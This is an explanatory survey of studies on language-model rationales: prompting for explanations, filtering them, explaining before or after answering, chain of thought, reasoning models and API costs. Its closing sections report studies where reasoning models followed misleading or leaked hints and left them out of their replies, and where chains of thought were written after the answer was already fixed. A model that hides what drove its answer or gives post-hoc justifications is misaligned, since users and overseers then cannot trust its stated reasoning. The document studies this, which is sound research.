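| Dataset | Examples from the dataset | Examples by the researchers | Researchers' examples plus a filter |
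|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% to 20.3% | 78.9% to 7.2% | 93.5% to 2.9% |
| ECQA | 34.4% to 52.7% | 45.7% to 44.5% | 70.1% to 19.9% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% to 63.6% | 40.7% to 49.6% | 43.2% to 49.9% |

When the examples in the prompt came from the datasets, GPT-3's explanations clearly beat only those in CoS-E, the weakest of the three datasets. The researchers then wrote their own explanations for the same 115 examples. One example has a premise about a person jumping a horse over a broken-down airplane and the hypothesis that the person is training the horse for a competition. The e-SNLI explanation, "the person is not necessarily training his horse", only restates the label "neutral". The researchers gave a reason for the label by writing that the jump could be part of such training but that the person could also be riding for pleasure.

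In a direct comparison, crowdworkers preferred the explanations GPT-3 wrote when prompted with the new examples to those it wrote with the old ones, by 79.6% to 6.9% for CoS-E, 74.7% to 15.9% for ECQA, and 42.4% to 30.8% for e-SNLI. When prompted with the CoS-E examples, GPT-3 had copied the dataset's recurring sentence about rivers that "flow trough valleys". Prompting makes such flaws easy to fix, because it requires rewriting only 115 explanations instead of a whole training set.

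The near-tie with ECQA probably makes GPT-3's explanations look better than they are. ECQA's explanations also refute the wrong choices, but the crowdworkers never saw those choices, so the refutations may have looked superfluous. ECQA was the only dataset whose explanations workers often judged to contain too much information.

Crowdworkers also rated explanations on seven qualities, and Wiegreffe and colleagues averaged the ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-3's grammar was almost perfect, but its explanations rarely added new information. For example, to explain why a person's bladder is empty immediately after peeing, GPT-3 wrote "After peeing, the bladder is empty." Its explanations scored 0.1 for new information on both tasks, compared with 0.6 for the explanations in ECQA and 0.2 for those in e-SNLI.

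Workers' overall ratings of whether an explanation was acceptable barely correlated with whether it added anything new (0.05), compared with 0.31 for grammar and 0.22 for supporting the label. High acceptability scores therefore don't mean that people learn something from the explanations.

### Do better examples also improve the answers?

When a model chooses the answer itself, the rationales in its prompt can also affect its accuracy. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including Mistral-7B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, with six examples in each prompt. The rationales came from people, from the tested model, or from another model (GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini) that explained the correct answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models.

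| Rationales in the prompt | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None, only questions and answers | 79.1% | 72.4% |
| Human-written | 77.3% | 72.6% |
| Written by the tested model | 75.3% | 71.1% |
| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| Written by o3-mini | 78.0% | 60.8% |

On these two datasets, rationales gave almost no benefit over plain examples, and the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. They helped much more on other tasks. With o3-mini's rationales, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 81.4% at spotting sarcasm and from 67.1% to 91.6% at evaluating logical expressions.

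The content of a rationale still mattered on e-SNLI. When Dhaini and colleagues randomly swapped human rationales between examples, accuracy was 10.6 points lower than with matching ones, although the same swap made practically no difference on ECQA. They also found that a model's own rationales were more useful as examples when they explained the correct answer than when they explained the model's original mistake. Someone who wants better answers might therefore try examples without rationales first. The stronger reason to include human-written rationales in a prompt is the quality of the explanations the model then writes.

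### Choosing the best of five explanations

Even with good examples in the prompt, GPT-3 wrote explanations that all three raters accepted for only 46.3% of CommonsenseQA questions and 31.5% of SNLI pairs. It generated these explanations by always choosing the most probable next word. Wiegreffe and colleagues then had GPT-3 write four more for each question, picking words at random according to their probabilities.

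The extra explanations were worse on average: all three raters accepted only 25.1% of them for CommonsenseQA and 11.3% for SNLI. But they were varied, and the share of questions with at least one unanimously accepted explanation among the five rose to 79.5% and 51.2%. Part of this increase comes from having five chances for three people to agree. The increase helps a user only if something can pick out the good explanation.

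For that purpose the researchers trained a filter. They fine-tuned T0-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, to predict whether people would find an explanation acceptable, given the question and its gold label. The training data for each task was about 4,500 of GPT-3's explanations, each with yes-or-no judgments from three crowdworkers. An explanation counted as acceptable in training if at least two crowdworkers approved. The system then outputs the explanation that the filter scores highest out of the five. The table shows how often all three raters accepted the chosen explanation.

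| Method of choosing | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Most probable according to GPT-3 | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Filter that reads only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Perfect choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

(The figures for a perfect choice differ slightly from the 79.5% and 51.2% above, apparently because the raters' judgments were not identical.)

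The filter closed between a quarter and a third of the gap between GPT-3's own preference and a perfect choice. The version without access to the question did about as well as GPT-3's own preference, which means that much of what raters accept can be detected from the explanation alone, for instance from its grammar. The full filter did better, so it must also have used how well the explanation fit the question.

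The filter worked nearly as well when the researchers trained it on one judgment per explanation instead of three, reaching 57.4% on CommonsenseQA and 38.5% on SNLI. A few thousand yes-or-no judgments can therefore replace much of the work of writing explanations. The filter scored 35.0% for SNLI on judgments from a new group of raters, so it had not merely learned the original group's preferences.

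The filter also favoured explanations with more content. In one example, the question was where there would be an auditorium with only a single person speaking, and the answer was "university campus". GPT-3's most probable explanation was that an auditorium is a large room for lectures, with no mention of universities. The filter instead selected the explanation that auditoriums on campuses often host lectures. On the CommonsenseQA questions where the filter changed the explanation, the score for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7, while grammar fell from 1.0 to 0.8.

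The filter made a large difference on CoS-E and ECQA in the comparison with crowdsourced explanations, but very little on e-SNLI. It changed 36.4% of the SNLI explanations, compared with 62.4% for CommonsenseQA, and for about half of the SNLI pairs, none of the five explanations was good enough for all three raters.

Yang and colleagues later used this kind of filter to remove poor explanations from training data. Their Acceptability score comes from a larger version of the filter and correlated at only 0.48 with human ratings. Both the score and the ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

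### Explaining an answer the model did not choose

Marasović and colleagues asked GPT-3 for an answer and a reason together, so it had to justify whatever answer it had just given. Wiegreffe and colleagues supplied the gold label, so GPT-3 also had to explain answers it would not have given. To see whether this mattered, they had GPT-3 answer the same questions in a separate run without explanations. It got 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 46% of the SNLI pairs right. They then compared its explanations for the questions it had got right with those for the questions it had got wrong.

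| | CommonsenseQA, right | CommonsenseQA, wrong | SNLI, right | SNLI, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable overall | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Supports the label | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Adds new information | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

On a scale from −1 to 1, the explanations were about equally acceptable whether or not GPT-3 had chosen the answer being explained. When it had chosen another answer, its explanations supported the label less well on CommonsenseQA but better on SNLI. An acceptable explanation from GPT-3 therefore doesn't indicate that GPT-3 would have chosen the answer it explains. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that GPT-3's explanations were not reliable enough for real-world use.

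The experiment shows that GPT-3 can write an acceptable reason for an answer it didn't pick. A joint model could use the same ability to justify an answer that it picked for some other reason. The experiment doesn't settle whether a joint model's explanations are faithful, because GPT-3 was explaining labels it had been given rather than its own choices. GPT-3 may also have had the relevant knowledge for questions it answered incorrectly, and seeing the correct label may have helped it use that knowledge.

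All the answers in this experiment were correct. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, also tested wrong ones, using the newer model GPT-4o. They had it write arguments for and against both the correct answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 questions, half from CommonsenseQA and half from Social IQA, a dataset about social situations. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is "bedroom". GPT-4o wrote that a bedroom is a private space, and also that it is an implausible choice because many people share their homes.

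People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The questions were everyday ones that the raters needed no help to answer. An argument for a wrong answer raised its average rating by 0.45 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.47 on Social IQA, while an argument against a correct answer lowered its rating by 1.08 and 1.39 points, respectively.

Arguments for correct answers lowered those answers' ratings by 0.44 and 0.26 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is "plausible", people take this to mean that it is plausible at most. If so, even a correct rationale for a correct answer can do harm, by making an obvious answer seem to need a defence.

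### The approaches side by side

The table lists the few-example methods alongside full fine-tuning. The last column reports researchers' findings for each approach, but the measures differ, so the findings can't be used to rank the approaches.

| Approach | Human rationales needed | Access to weights | Who chooses the answer | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning (WT5-11B, Narang and colleagues) | About 549,000 for e-SNLI, though 100 gave good results | Yes | The model | Most raters approved 90% of e-SNLI explanations |
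| Fine-tuning on a few examples (3B model, Marasović and colleagues) | 48 per task | Yes | The model | Plausibility 43.4 out of 100, for correct answers only |
| Prompting for answer and reason (GPT-3, Marasović and colleagues) | 28 to 45 per prompt | No | The model | Plausibility 50.6 out of 100, for correct answers only |
| Prompting for the reason alone (GPT-3, Wiegreffe and colleagues) | 8 to 24 per prompt, from a pool of 115 | No | The researchers, who supply the gold label | All three raters accepted 46.3% (CommonsenseQA) and 31.5% (SNLI) |
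| The same with five attempts and a filter | The same pool, plus judgments of about 4,500 generated explanations per task | Only for the filter | The researchers, who supply the gold label | All three raters accepted 59.9% and 38.7% |

Prompting for the explanation alone suits someone who already has answers and wants explanations for them, for example to build a training set. It can't replace a joint model for someone who also needs the answer. A user could first ask the model for an answer and then use it in the prompt in place of the gold label, but any mistake in the answer would carry over into the explanation.

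### Ratings of newer models

The GPT-3 results date from 2021, and raters judge explanations from newer models much more favourably. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) reports a small study of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 on ECQA and a set of easy science questions. Three graduate students gave the original models' explanations an average plausibility of 2.92 out of 3. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to distinguish good models on a simple plausibility scale. The study is also too small to be strong evidence, since it covered only 80 explanations, half of them from models that had received extra training.

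Generated explanations can also score higher than human-written ones. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) compares explanations of how an unusual outcome could follow from a scene in a picture. On a five-point scale for specificity, human explanations averaged 2.29, generated ones 3.46, and human explanations that GPT-4o had revised 3.63. The researchers found the human explanations more diverse than the generated ones, so specificity is only part of what makes an explanation good.

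Raters still find faults in rationales when they ask more demanding questions about them. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B predicted grammatical features of languages from evidence in its prompt and gave a rationale for each prediction. Its predictions were good, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.915 out of 1, but annotators found that, on average, 20.9% of its rationales contradicted the evidence. The annotators agreed only moderately about which ones did, so the exact share is uncertain. A rater who asks only whether a rationale sounds convincing could miss such a contradiction, because finding it requires checking the rationale against the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore has annotators score contradictions, missing points and redundancy separately from overall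 quality.

Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute the explanations' high plausibility partly to the training of current models, which rewards coherent and helpful-sounding text, and partly to the models' tendency to agree with users. Neither makes an explanation more accurate. In a user study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more explanations convinced people that an answer was correct, the worse people became at noticing wrong answers. Participants who found an explanation unhelpful did better, mainly because most answers with such explanations were wrong, so distrusting them was usually right.

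## Explaining before or after the answer

Marasović and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to give an answer and then a reason. If the examples in the prompt put the reason first, the model does too, so researchers can compare the two orders without retraining it.

Because a model writes from left to right, its rationale can influence the answer only if it comes first (explain-then-predict), not if it comes second (predict-then-explain). The explanations in the prompt's examples, however, can affect the answer in either order, because all the examples come before the new question. If $E$ stands for those examples, the probability of an answer is

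$$p(O \mid I, E) \;\text{ when the answer comes first,} \qquad p(O \mid I, E, R) \;\text{ when the rationale comes first.}$$

The new rationale $R$ appears only on the right, while $E$ appears on both sides. If a model answers first and still does better than with unexplained examples, the improvement must come from the explanations in the examples.

In *Can Language Models Learn from Explanations in Context?* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues put an explanation after each example's answer and found that this could improve the answers of large models. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this order the key difference between their method and chain-of-thought prompting.

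### Four models, three datasets, both orders

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared the two orders with each other and with plain examples. They used OPT, an open model from Meta with 175 billion weights, the original GPT-3, and two later OpenAI models trained to follow instructions, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002. Each model answered 250 questions from each of three datasets:

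- **SYNTH** has artificial questions that require two facts from a short text. One text states that Mary hangs out with Danielle, James hangs out with Thomas, Danielle is a student and Thomas is a plumber. The question is "Who hangs out with a student?", the answer is "Mary", and the explanation is "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle."
- **AdvHotpot** has questions that combine facts from two paragraphs, with two misleading paragraphs beside them. The researchers balanced questions that InstructGPT got right with questions it got wrong, which keeps its accuracy near 50%.
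- **e-SNLI** is the natural language inference dataset with human-written explanations.

The prompts held 16, 6 and 32 examples respectively, about as many as would fit. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent without explanations, with the explanation before the answer, and with the explanation after the answer, in that order.

| Model | SYNTH | AdvHotpot | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5 / 29.6 / 40.2 | 49.7 / 52.6 / 43.3 | 44.0 / 39.3 / 43.4 |
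| GPT-3 | 49.5 / 47.1 / 51.3 | 49.1 / 54.1 / 48.7 | 43.3 / 40.4 / 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | 54.8 / 58.5 / 53.6 | 53.2 / 58.2 / 51.5 | 56.8 / 41.8 / 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 / 86.9 / 81.1 | 77.7 / 82.4 / 77.2 | 69.1 / 75.6 / 69.4 |

Explaining before answering raised every model's accuracy on AdvHotpot, by 2.9 to 5.0 points, but lowered it for three of the four models on e-SNLI. InstructGPT's accuracy on e-SNLI fell from 56.8% with the plain prompt to 41.8%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, but rose slightly when it answered first and then explained. Only text-davinci-002 gained on all three datasets by explaining first.

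Differences of a few points mean little here, because the test sets are small and the results depend on which examples are in the prompt. When text-davinci-002 explained before answering, its accuracy across three sets of e-SNLI examples had a standard deviation of 7.6 points, more than the 6.5-point gain from explaining first.

On SYNTH, text-davinci-002 also gained 9.1 points when it answered before explaining. The explanations it wrote can't have caused that gain, so more than half of its 14.9-point gain from explaining first may come from having explanations in the prompt's examples. OpenAI had not published how this model differed from InstructGPT, and Ye and Durrett were reluctant to draw scientific conclusions from its results.

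### Factual and consistent explanations

Ye and Durrett also checked whether the explanations were factual and consistent, though neither check measures faithfulness. An explanation is factual if it agrees with the text in the question, and consistent if the model's answer follows from it.

One AdvHotpot question asked InstructGPT how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has. According to the paragraphs provided, Shōji is known for *Seito Shokun!*, which has 24 volumes. A misleading paragraph gives 64 volumes for a different title. InstructGPT correctly identified *Seito Shokun!*, but then stated that it has 64 chapters and answered "64". The explanation is consistent, because the answer follows from it, but it isn't factual, because the number belongs to the other title. A reader would have to check the paragraphs to notice the error.

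InstructGPT failed in the opposite way when asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. It first explained, correctly, that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, but then gave the wrong answer, "George Atzerodt".

On SYNTH, software could make both checks for all four models. Each cell gives the percentage with the explanation first, then with the answer first. The accuracy figures differ slightly from those in the earlier table because they come from a single set of examples.

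| Model | Accuracy | Factual | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 30.0 / 39.6 | 77.2 / 64.0 | 47.2 / 81.2 |
| GPT-3 | 46.8 / 52.4 | 59.2 / 52.4 | 64.8 / 83.2 |
| InstructGPT | 58.4 / 54.8 | 72.8 / 51.6 | 64.8 / 95.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 86.0 / 81.6 | 91.6 / 83.2 | 85.2 / 96.4 |

Every model's explanations were more factual but less consistent when they came before the answer. This is probably because a model that has already answered writes an explanation to fit that answer. If it has wrongly answered "James" to the question about the student, it can justify this only with a false statement, such as "Thomas is a student and James hangs out with Thomas." A model that explains first has no earlier answer to fit and can copy two true sentences from the text, but it may then fail to draw the right conclusion from them.

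The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On AdvHotpot, InstructGPT's explanations were more factual (79.6% against 69.2%) and more consistent (91.2% against 82.0%) when they came before the answer. On e-SNLI, 98.8% of InstructGPT's answer-first explanations were consistent, though only 62.0% of the answers were right. The researchers didn't judge factuality on e-SNLI because the explanations there often rely on outside knowledge that can't be checked against the sentence pair.

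### Using a doubtful explanation as a warning

A false explanation can still be a useful sign that the answer is wrong. On SYNTH, InstructGPT gave either a correct answer with a factual explanation or a wrong answer with a nonfactual one in 89.6% of cases when it answered first, but in only 66.5% when it explained first.

Ye and Durrett used this to correct answers. They took InstructGPT's five most probable answers to each SYNTH question, each followed by its explanation, and had software check whether both halves of the explanation matched sentences in the text. The software chose the most probable answer with a factual explanation. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. The explanations determined which of the five answers the software chose, though none changed the answer that came before it.

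Ordinary text doesn't allow such exact matching, so for e-SNLI the researchers scored each explanation by the share of its words that also appear in the premise. They then trained a small model to adjust InstructGPT's label probabilities:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(W[p; v] + b)$$

Here $p$ holds the original probabilities of the three labels, $v$ is the overlap score, and $W$ and $b$ are a few parameters learned in training. Softmax turns the results back into probabilities. With 128 labelled examples, only 32 of which needed explanations, accuracy reached 68.5%. The same adjustment without the overlap score reached 65.4%, so the explanations added about three points.

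For AdvHotpot, the system used the score to decide which questions to leave unanswered, which also worked better than using InstructGPT's confidence alone. But word overlap is a weak signal, as the researchers acknowledge. In the manga example, the error is a single number that appears elsewhere in the question's text.

### Why arithmetic gained more

In the same year that Ye and Durrett reported modest results, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found much larger gains from explaining first. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they prompted models with eight arithmetic problems whose reasoning they had written out. With these examples, Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, solved 56.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 17.9% when the examples gave only answers.

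The same method improved PaLM's results on commonsense questions only slightly, from 78.1% to 79.9% on CommonsenseQA, though PaLM gained 9.2 points on StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts. The model text-davinci-002, which Ye and Durrett also tested, showed the same contrast, rising from 15.6% to 46.9% on GSM8K but falling from 79.5% to 73.5% on CommonsenseQA.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the order mattered by putting the reasoning after the answer. They used LaMDA, another Google model, with 137 billion weights.

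| Task | Answers only | Reasoning first | Reasoning after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 6.5% | 14.3% | 6.1% |
| Joining the last letters of two names | 5.8% | 77.5% | 0.0% |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 49.0% | 99.6% | 50.2% |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 59.5% | 85.8% | 63.0% |

Reasoning in the examples was therefore almost useless on these tasks unless the model also wrote its own reasoning before answering. Writing extra characters before the answer wasn't enough either. When the model first wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, it solved 6.4% of the GSM8K problems.

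In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples in the prompt gave only answers, the model answered 27. When they included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. The 3 was already in the text when the model had to add 6, so it didn't have to do both calculations at once. Writing out the reasoning helps more on problems with more steps. On single-step arithmetic problems, text-davinci-002 got 90.9% right without reasoning and 88.8% with it, but on multi-step problems its accuracy rose from 33.8% to 91.7%.

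Textual inference often has no intermediate result for a model to write down before answering. In an e-SNLI example from Ye and Durrett, a woman in a wheelchair follows a toddler, and the hypothesis calls her his grandmother. The explanation, "the woman may not be his grandmother", is a single judgment, and a model that can make it can already choose "neutral". A model that explains first makes the same judgment in a sentence instead of a label, and a mistake in that sentence can carry over into the answer. This may be part of why InstructGPT did so badly on e-SNLI when it explained first.

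The effect of reasoning before answering also depends on model size. Wei and colleagues found that models with fewer than about 10 billion weights mostly did worse with chain of thought, because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Even among large models, the gains depend on the task, so no single prompting study could settle when reasoning first is worthwhile.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons of performance with and without chain of thought from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised performance by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without. They also tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and CommonsenseQA was among the datasets with little or no gain. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, up to 95%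 of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

Sprague and colleagues then separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from execution, such as solving those equations. Chain of thought helped mainly with execution. Models did even better when they wrote only the plan and a conventional program carried it out, but no such program exists for commonsense questions.

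### What the order does to the explanation

Most of these comparisons score only the answer. *FEANEL* (2025), a benchmark for analysing errors in pupils' English writing, also scored the explanation. With a simple prompt and no example, GPT-4o classified errors better when it explained them first, but its explanations were worse. With a detailed prompt and one worked example, explaining first was better on almost every measure. Someone who mainly wants good explanations therefore can't choose the order by answer accuracy alone.

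A model can also give different answers to the same question depending on whether it explains first or answers first. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) proposes using such disagreements to test reliability, since at least one of the two answers must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence of reliability, because a model can make the same mistake in both orders.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought without being asked, so telling them to think step by step adds little. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 198 difficult science questions, asking each question 25 times. The instruction raised average accuracy by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among models without built-in reasoning, it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy by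 13.5 points. But it also made some answers less stable. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 points.

A better test for a reasoning model is to switch its reasoning off. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) did this with a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) did it with Claude Opus 4 on the American law school admission test. *BrainBench* (2026) used commonsense puzzles designed to trick models. The table shows how much higher accuracy was with reasoning on.

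| Model | Task | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | MATH-500, competition mathematics | 15.2 |
| The same model | GSM8K | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LSAT logical reasoning | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LSAT reading comprehension | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | BrainBench | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | BrainBench | 3.0 |

The contrast between mathematics and language seems to persist, although Claude Opus 4 had little room to improve on its nearly perfect LSAT score. On BrainBench, reasoning also made the models worse in several puzzle categories. Results on other language tasks are mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series on questions about what people know and intend. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark but worse in every comparison on another.

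Switching off a model's reasoning doesn't always make it answer directly. The smaller DeepSeek-trained model still wrote an average of 1,411 tokens per MATH-500 problem with its reasoning off. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing had prevented the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answers. They forced direct answers by writing the opening of the answer for the model and letting it generate at most 16 more tokens.

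Ariel and colleagues found that chain of thought raised the MATH-500 score of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max by 2.7 points compared with only asking for a direct answer, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing one. Studies that only ask for direct answers can therefore greatly underestimate what reasoning contributes. But on HotpotQA, the dataset behind AdvHotpot, the median gain across 29 open models was only 0.7 points, so flawed measurement doesn't fully explain the small benefit for questions about a text. Ariel and colleagues also note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

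Reasoning can even be a disadvantage when the expected answer depends on how people ordinarily understand a sentence. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) asked models whether conclusions followed from premises. In one example, the premise is that 2 + 2 does not equal 5, and the conclusion is that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. Classical logic accepts this inference because it treats any conditional with a false "if" clause as true, but most people would reject it. Reasoning models accepted nearly all inferences of this kind. Non-reasoning models prompted for a chain of thought often came closer to everyday judgment, even when both kinds of model were built from the same base model.

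*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports a related shift in 30 of 40 open reasoning models, which interpreted "some" and "or" more literally when they reasoned before answering. On a literal reading, "some guests left" is true even if all of them did. Formal logic supports these answers, so they aren't necessarily errors. But crowdworkers labeled datasets like e-SNLI, and a model that follows formal logic more strictly than they did could lose accuracy there.

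### Two texts from one model

After its chain of thought and its answer, a reasoning model may also explain the answer to the user. If $C$ is the chain of thought and $R$ is the explanation to the user, the probability of the whole output is

$$p(C, O, R \mid I) = p(C \mid I)\; p(O \mid I, C)\; p(R \mid I, C, O)$$

The answer depends on the input and the chain of thought, but not on $R$, so the explanation to the user is predict-then-explain even though the model reasoned first. Suppose a model gets the hamburger question, compares the three choices in its chain of thought and settles on "have fun". It then tells the user, "Have fun. People often share a meal to enjoy each other's company." The second sentence did not influence the choice. Putting it before "have fun" would make little difference if the model had already settled on the answer in its chain of thought.

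A chain of thought may not affect the answer, even though the model writes it first. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that, in the models it examined, the final answer could often be predicted from the model's internal state before the model had written any reasoning.

A model can draw on its chain of thought when it writes the explanation, but it can also leave out whatever mattered there. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the chains of thought and explanations of 12 open reasoning models on questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. Young searched both texts for words related to the hint in the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

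| Where the hint's keywords appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Text shown to the user only | 0.5% |

In more than half of these cases, someone who read only the reply would have found no mention of a hint that appears in the chain of thought. The share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and it also depended on the hint. When models followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both the chain of thought and the reply 58.8% of the time, but for hints involving leaked or unauthorised information, the keywords appeared only in the chain of thought in 62.7% of cases.

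Keyword matching probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. A chain of thought is typically thousands of tokens long, so common words such as "source" and "pattern" have many chances to appear by accident, while a short reply leaves out most things. Young suggests that the omissions result from training rather than deliberate deception, because a model can be rewarded for a correct answer without repeating its reasoning in the reply.

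## What rationales cost through an API

Marasović and colleagues paid $1,050 to evaluate GPT-3 with a single prompt. At that price, they didn't search for better wordings, and they tested GPT-3 on 18 questions from each split of a dataset instead of 350. Using 350 questions per split would have cost about $20,400 at the same rate per question. Trying eight wordings, as they did with UnifiedQA on e-SNLI, would have cost $8,400 even with 18 questions per split.

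These savings made the GPT-3 results less certain. GPT-3's accuracy on ECQA has a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for the 3B model. On ComVE, the researchers asked GPT-3 which statement makes more sense, but asked the fine-tuned models which is more nonsensical. Without a prompt search, they couldn't tell whether this difference mattered. Prompt wording alone had changed UnifiedQA's accuracy on e-SNLI by more than 30 points, so a better prompt might have raised GPT-3's scores considerably.

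### The price of a call

Providers charge for each token, usually more for output than for input. The cost of an evaluation is

$$\text{cost} = N\,(T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where $N$ is the number of calls (requests to the model), $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the tokens in each call's input and output, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. The model doesn't remember the worked examples from one call to the next, so every call has to include them again:

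$$T_{\text{in}} = k\,(q + r) + n$$

Here $k$ is the number of examples, $q$ is the length of an example's question and answer, $r$ is the length of its rationale, and $n$ is the combined length of the instructions and the new question. Asking for rationales therefore adds $k \times r$ tokens to the input but only about $r$ to the output.

For one FEB task, GPT-3 answered 60 × 18 = 1,080 questions. Suppose each prompt held 38 examples, each with 30 tokens for the question and answer and 20 for the rationale, and the new question and instructions took 50 more. The input is then 1,950 tokens, close to GPT-3's limit of about 2,048. The output is 25 tokens, 5 for the answer and 20 for the rationale. Rationales make up 760 of the input tokens. Without them, all 48 training examples would have fitted into the prompt, so rationales limited the number of examples as well as raising the price.

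The billing company Metronome gives GPT-3's launch price as $60 per million tokens for both input and output. At that price, the 1,080 calls for each dataset cost about $128. Marasović and colleagues tested GPT-3 on five datasets (the four in FEB, plus CoS-E in an appendix), so the total would be about $640. The other $410 or so may have paid for trial runs or repeated calls, but they don't itemise the $1,050.

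The table uses the same token counts with November 2026 prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*. Models divide text into tokens differently, so real bills would vary somewhat. The last column adds 1,000 tokens of reasoning to each call, and providers bill these tokens as output.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 1,080 calls | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
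| GPT-3 at launch | $60 / $60 | $127.98 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $22.41 | $76.41 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $17.93 | $61.13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $4.48 | $15.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.22 | $0.76 |

The cheapest models would generate rationales for less than a five-hundredth of GPT-3's price. The savings are smaller with the strongest models because they reason before answering, and users can't always avoid paying for that reasoning. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's newest flagship costs the same per token as Claude Fable 5.2, and its API rejects requests to turn reasoning off.

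For Claude Fable 5.2, reasoning also raises output's share of the bill from 6% to 72%. With or without reasoning, the rationales that the user reads cost only 86 cents for all 1,080 questions.

Two discounts reduce these figures. The first is prompt caching, in which the provider stores its processing of text that many calls share, such as the worked examples. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes. Reading it back costs 2.5% to 10% of the normal price, depending on the model, with Claude Fable 5.2 at the lowest rate. If all 18 questions in a split share the same examples, and the prompt is long enough for the provider to cache, the bill falls from $17.93 to $3.04. With reasoning, it falls only from $61.13 to $46.24, because each call still generates its own reasoning.

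Both companies also charge half price for batches, in which the user sends many requests at once and waits for the results. Anthropic lets users combine this discount with caching, which would bring the evaluation with reasoning down to about $23. But calls in a batch may run at the same time, so some could miss the cache and cost more.

### People and small models

Having people rate rationales can now cost more than generating them. Marasović and colleagues paid raters $1 for every ten questions. Three raters judged 360 explanations for each of four tasks, so rating GPT-3's explanations cost about $432 before any platform fees, less than half of what GPT-3 cost. At full price and with reasoning, Claude Fable 5.2 could now generate the answers and rationales for four tasks for about $245.

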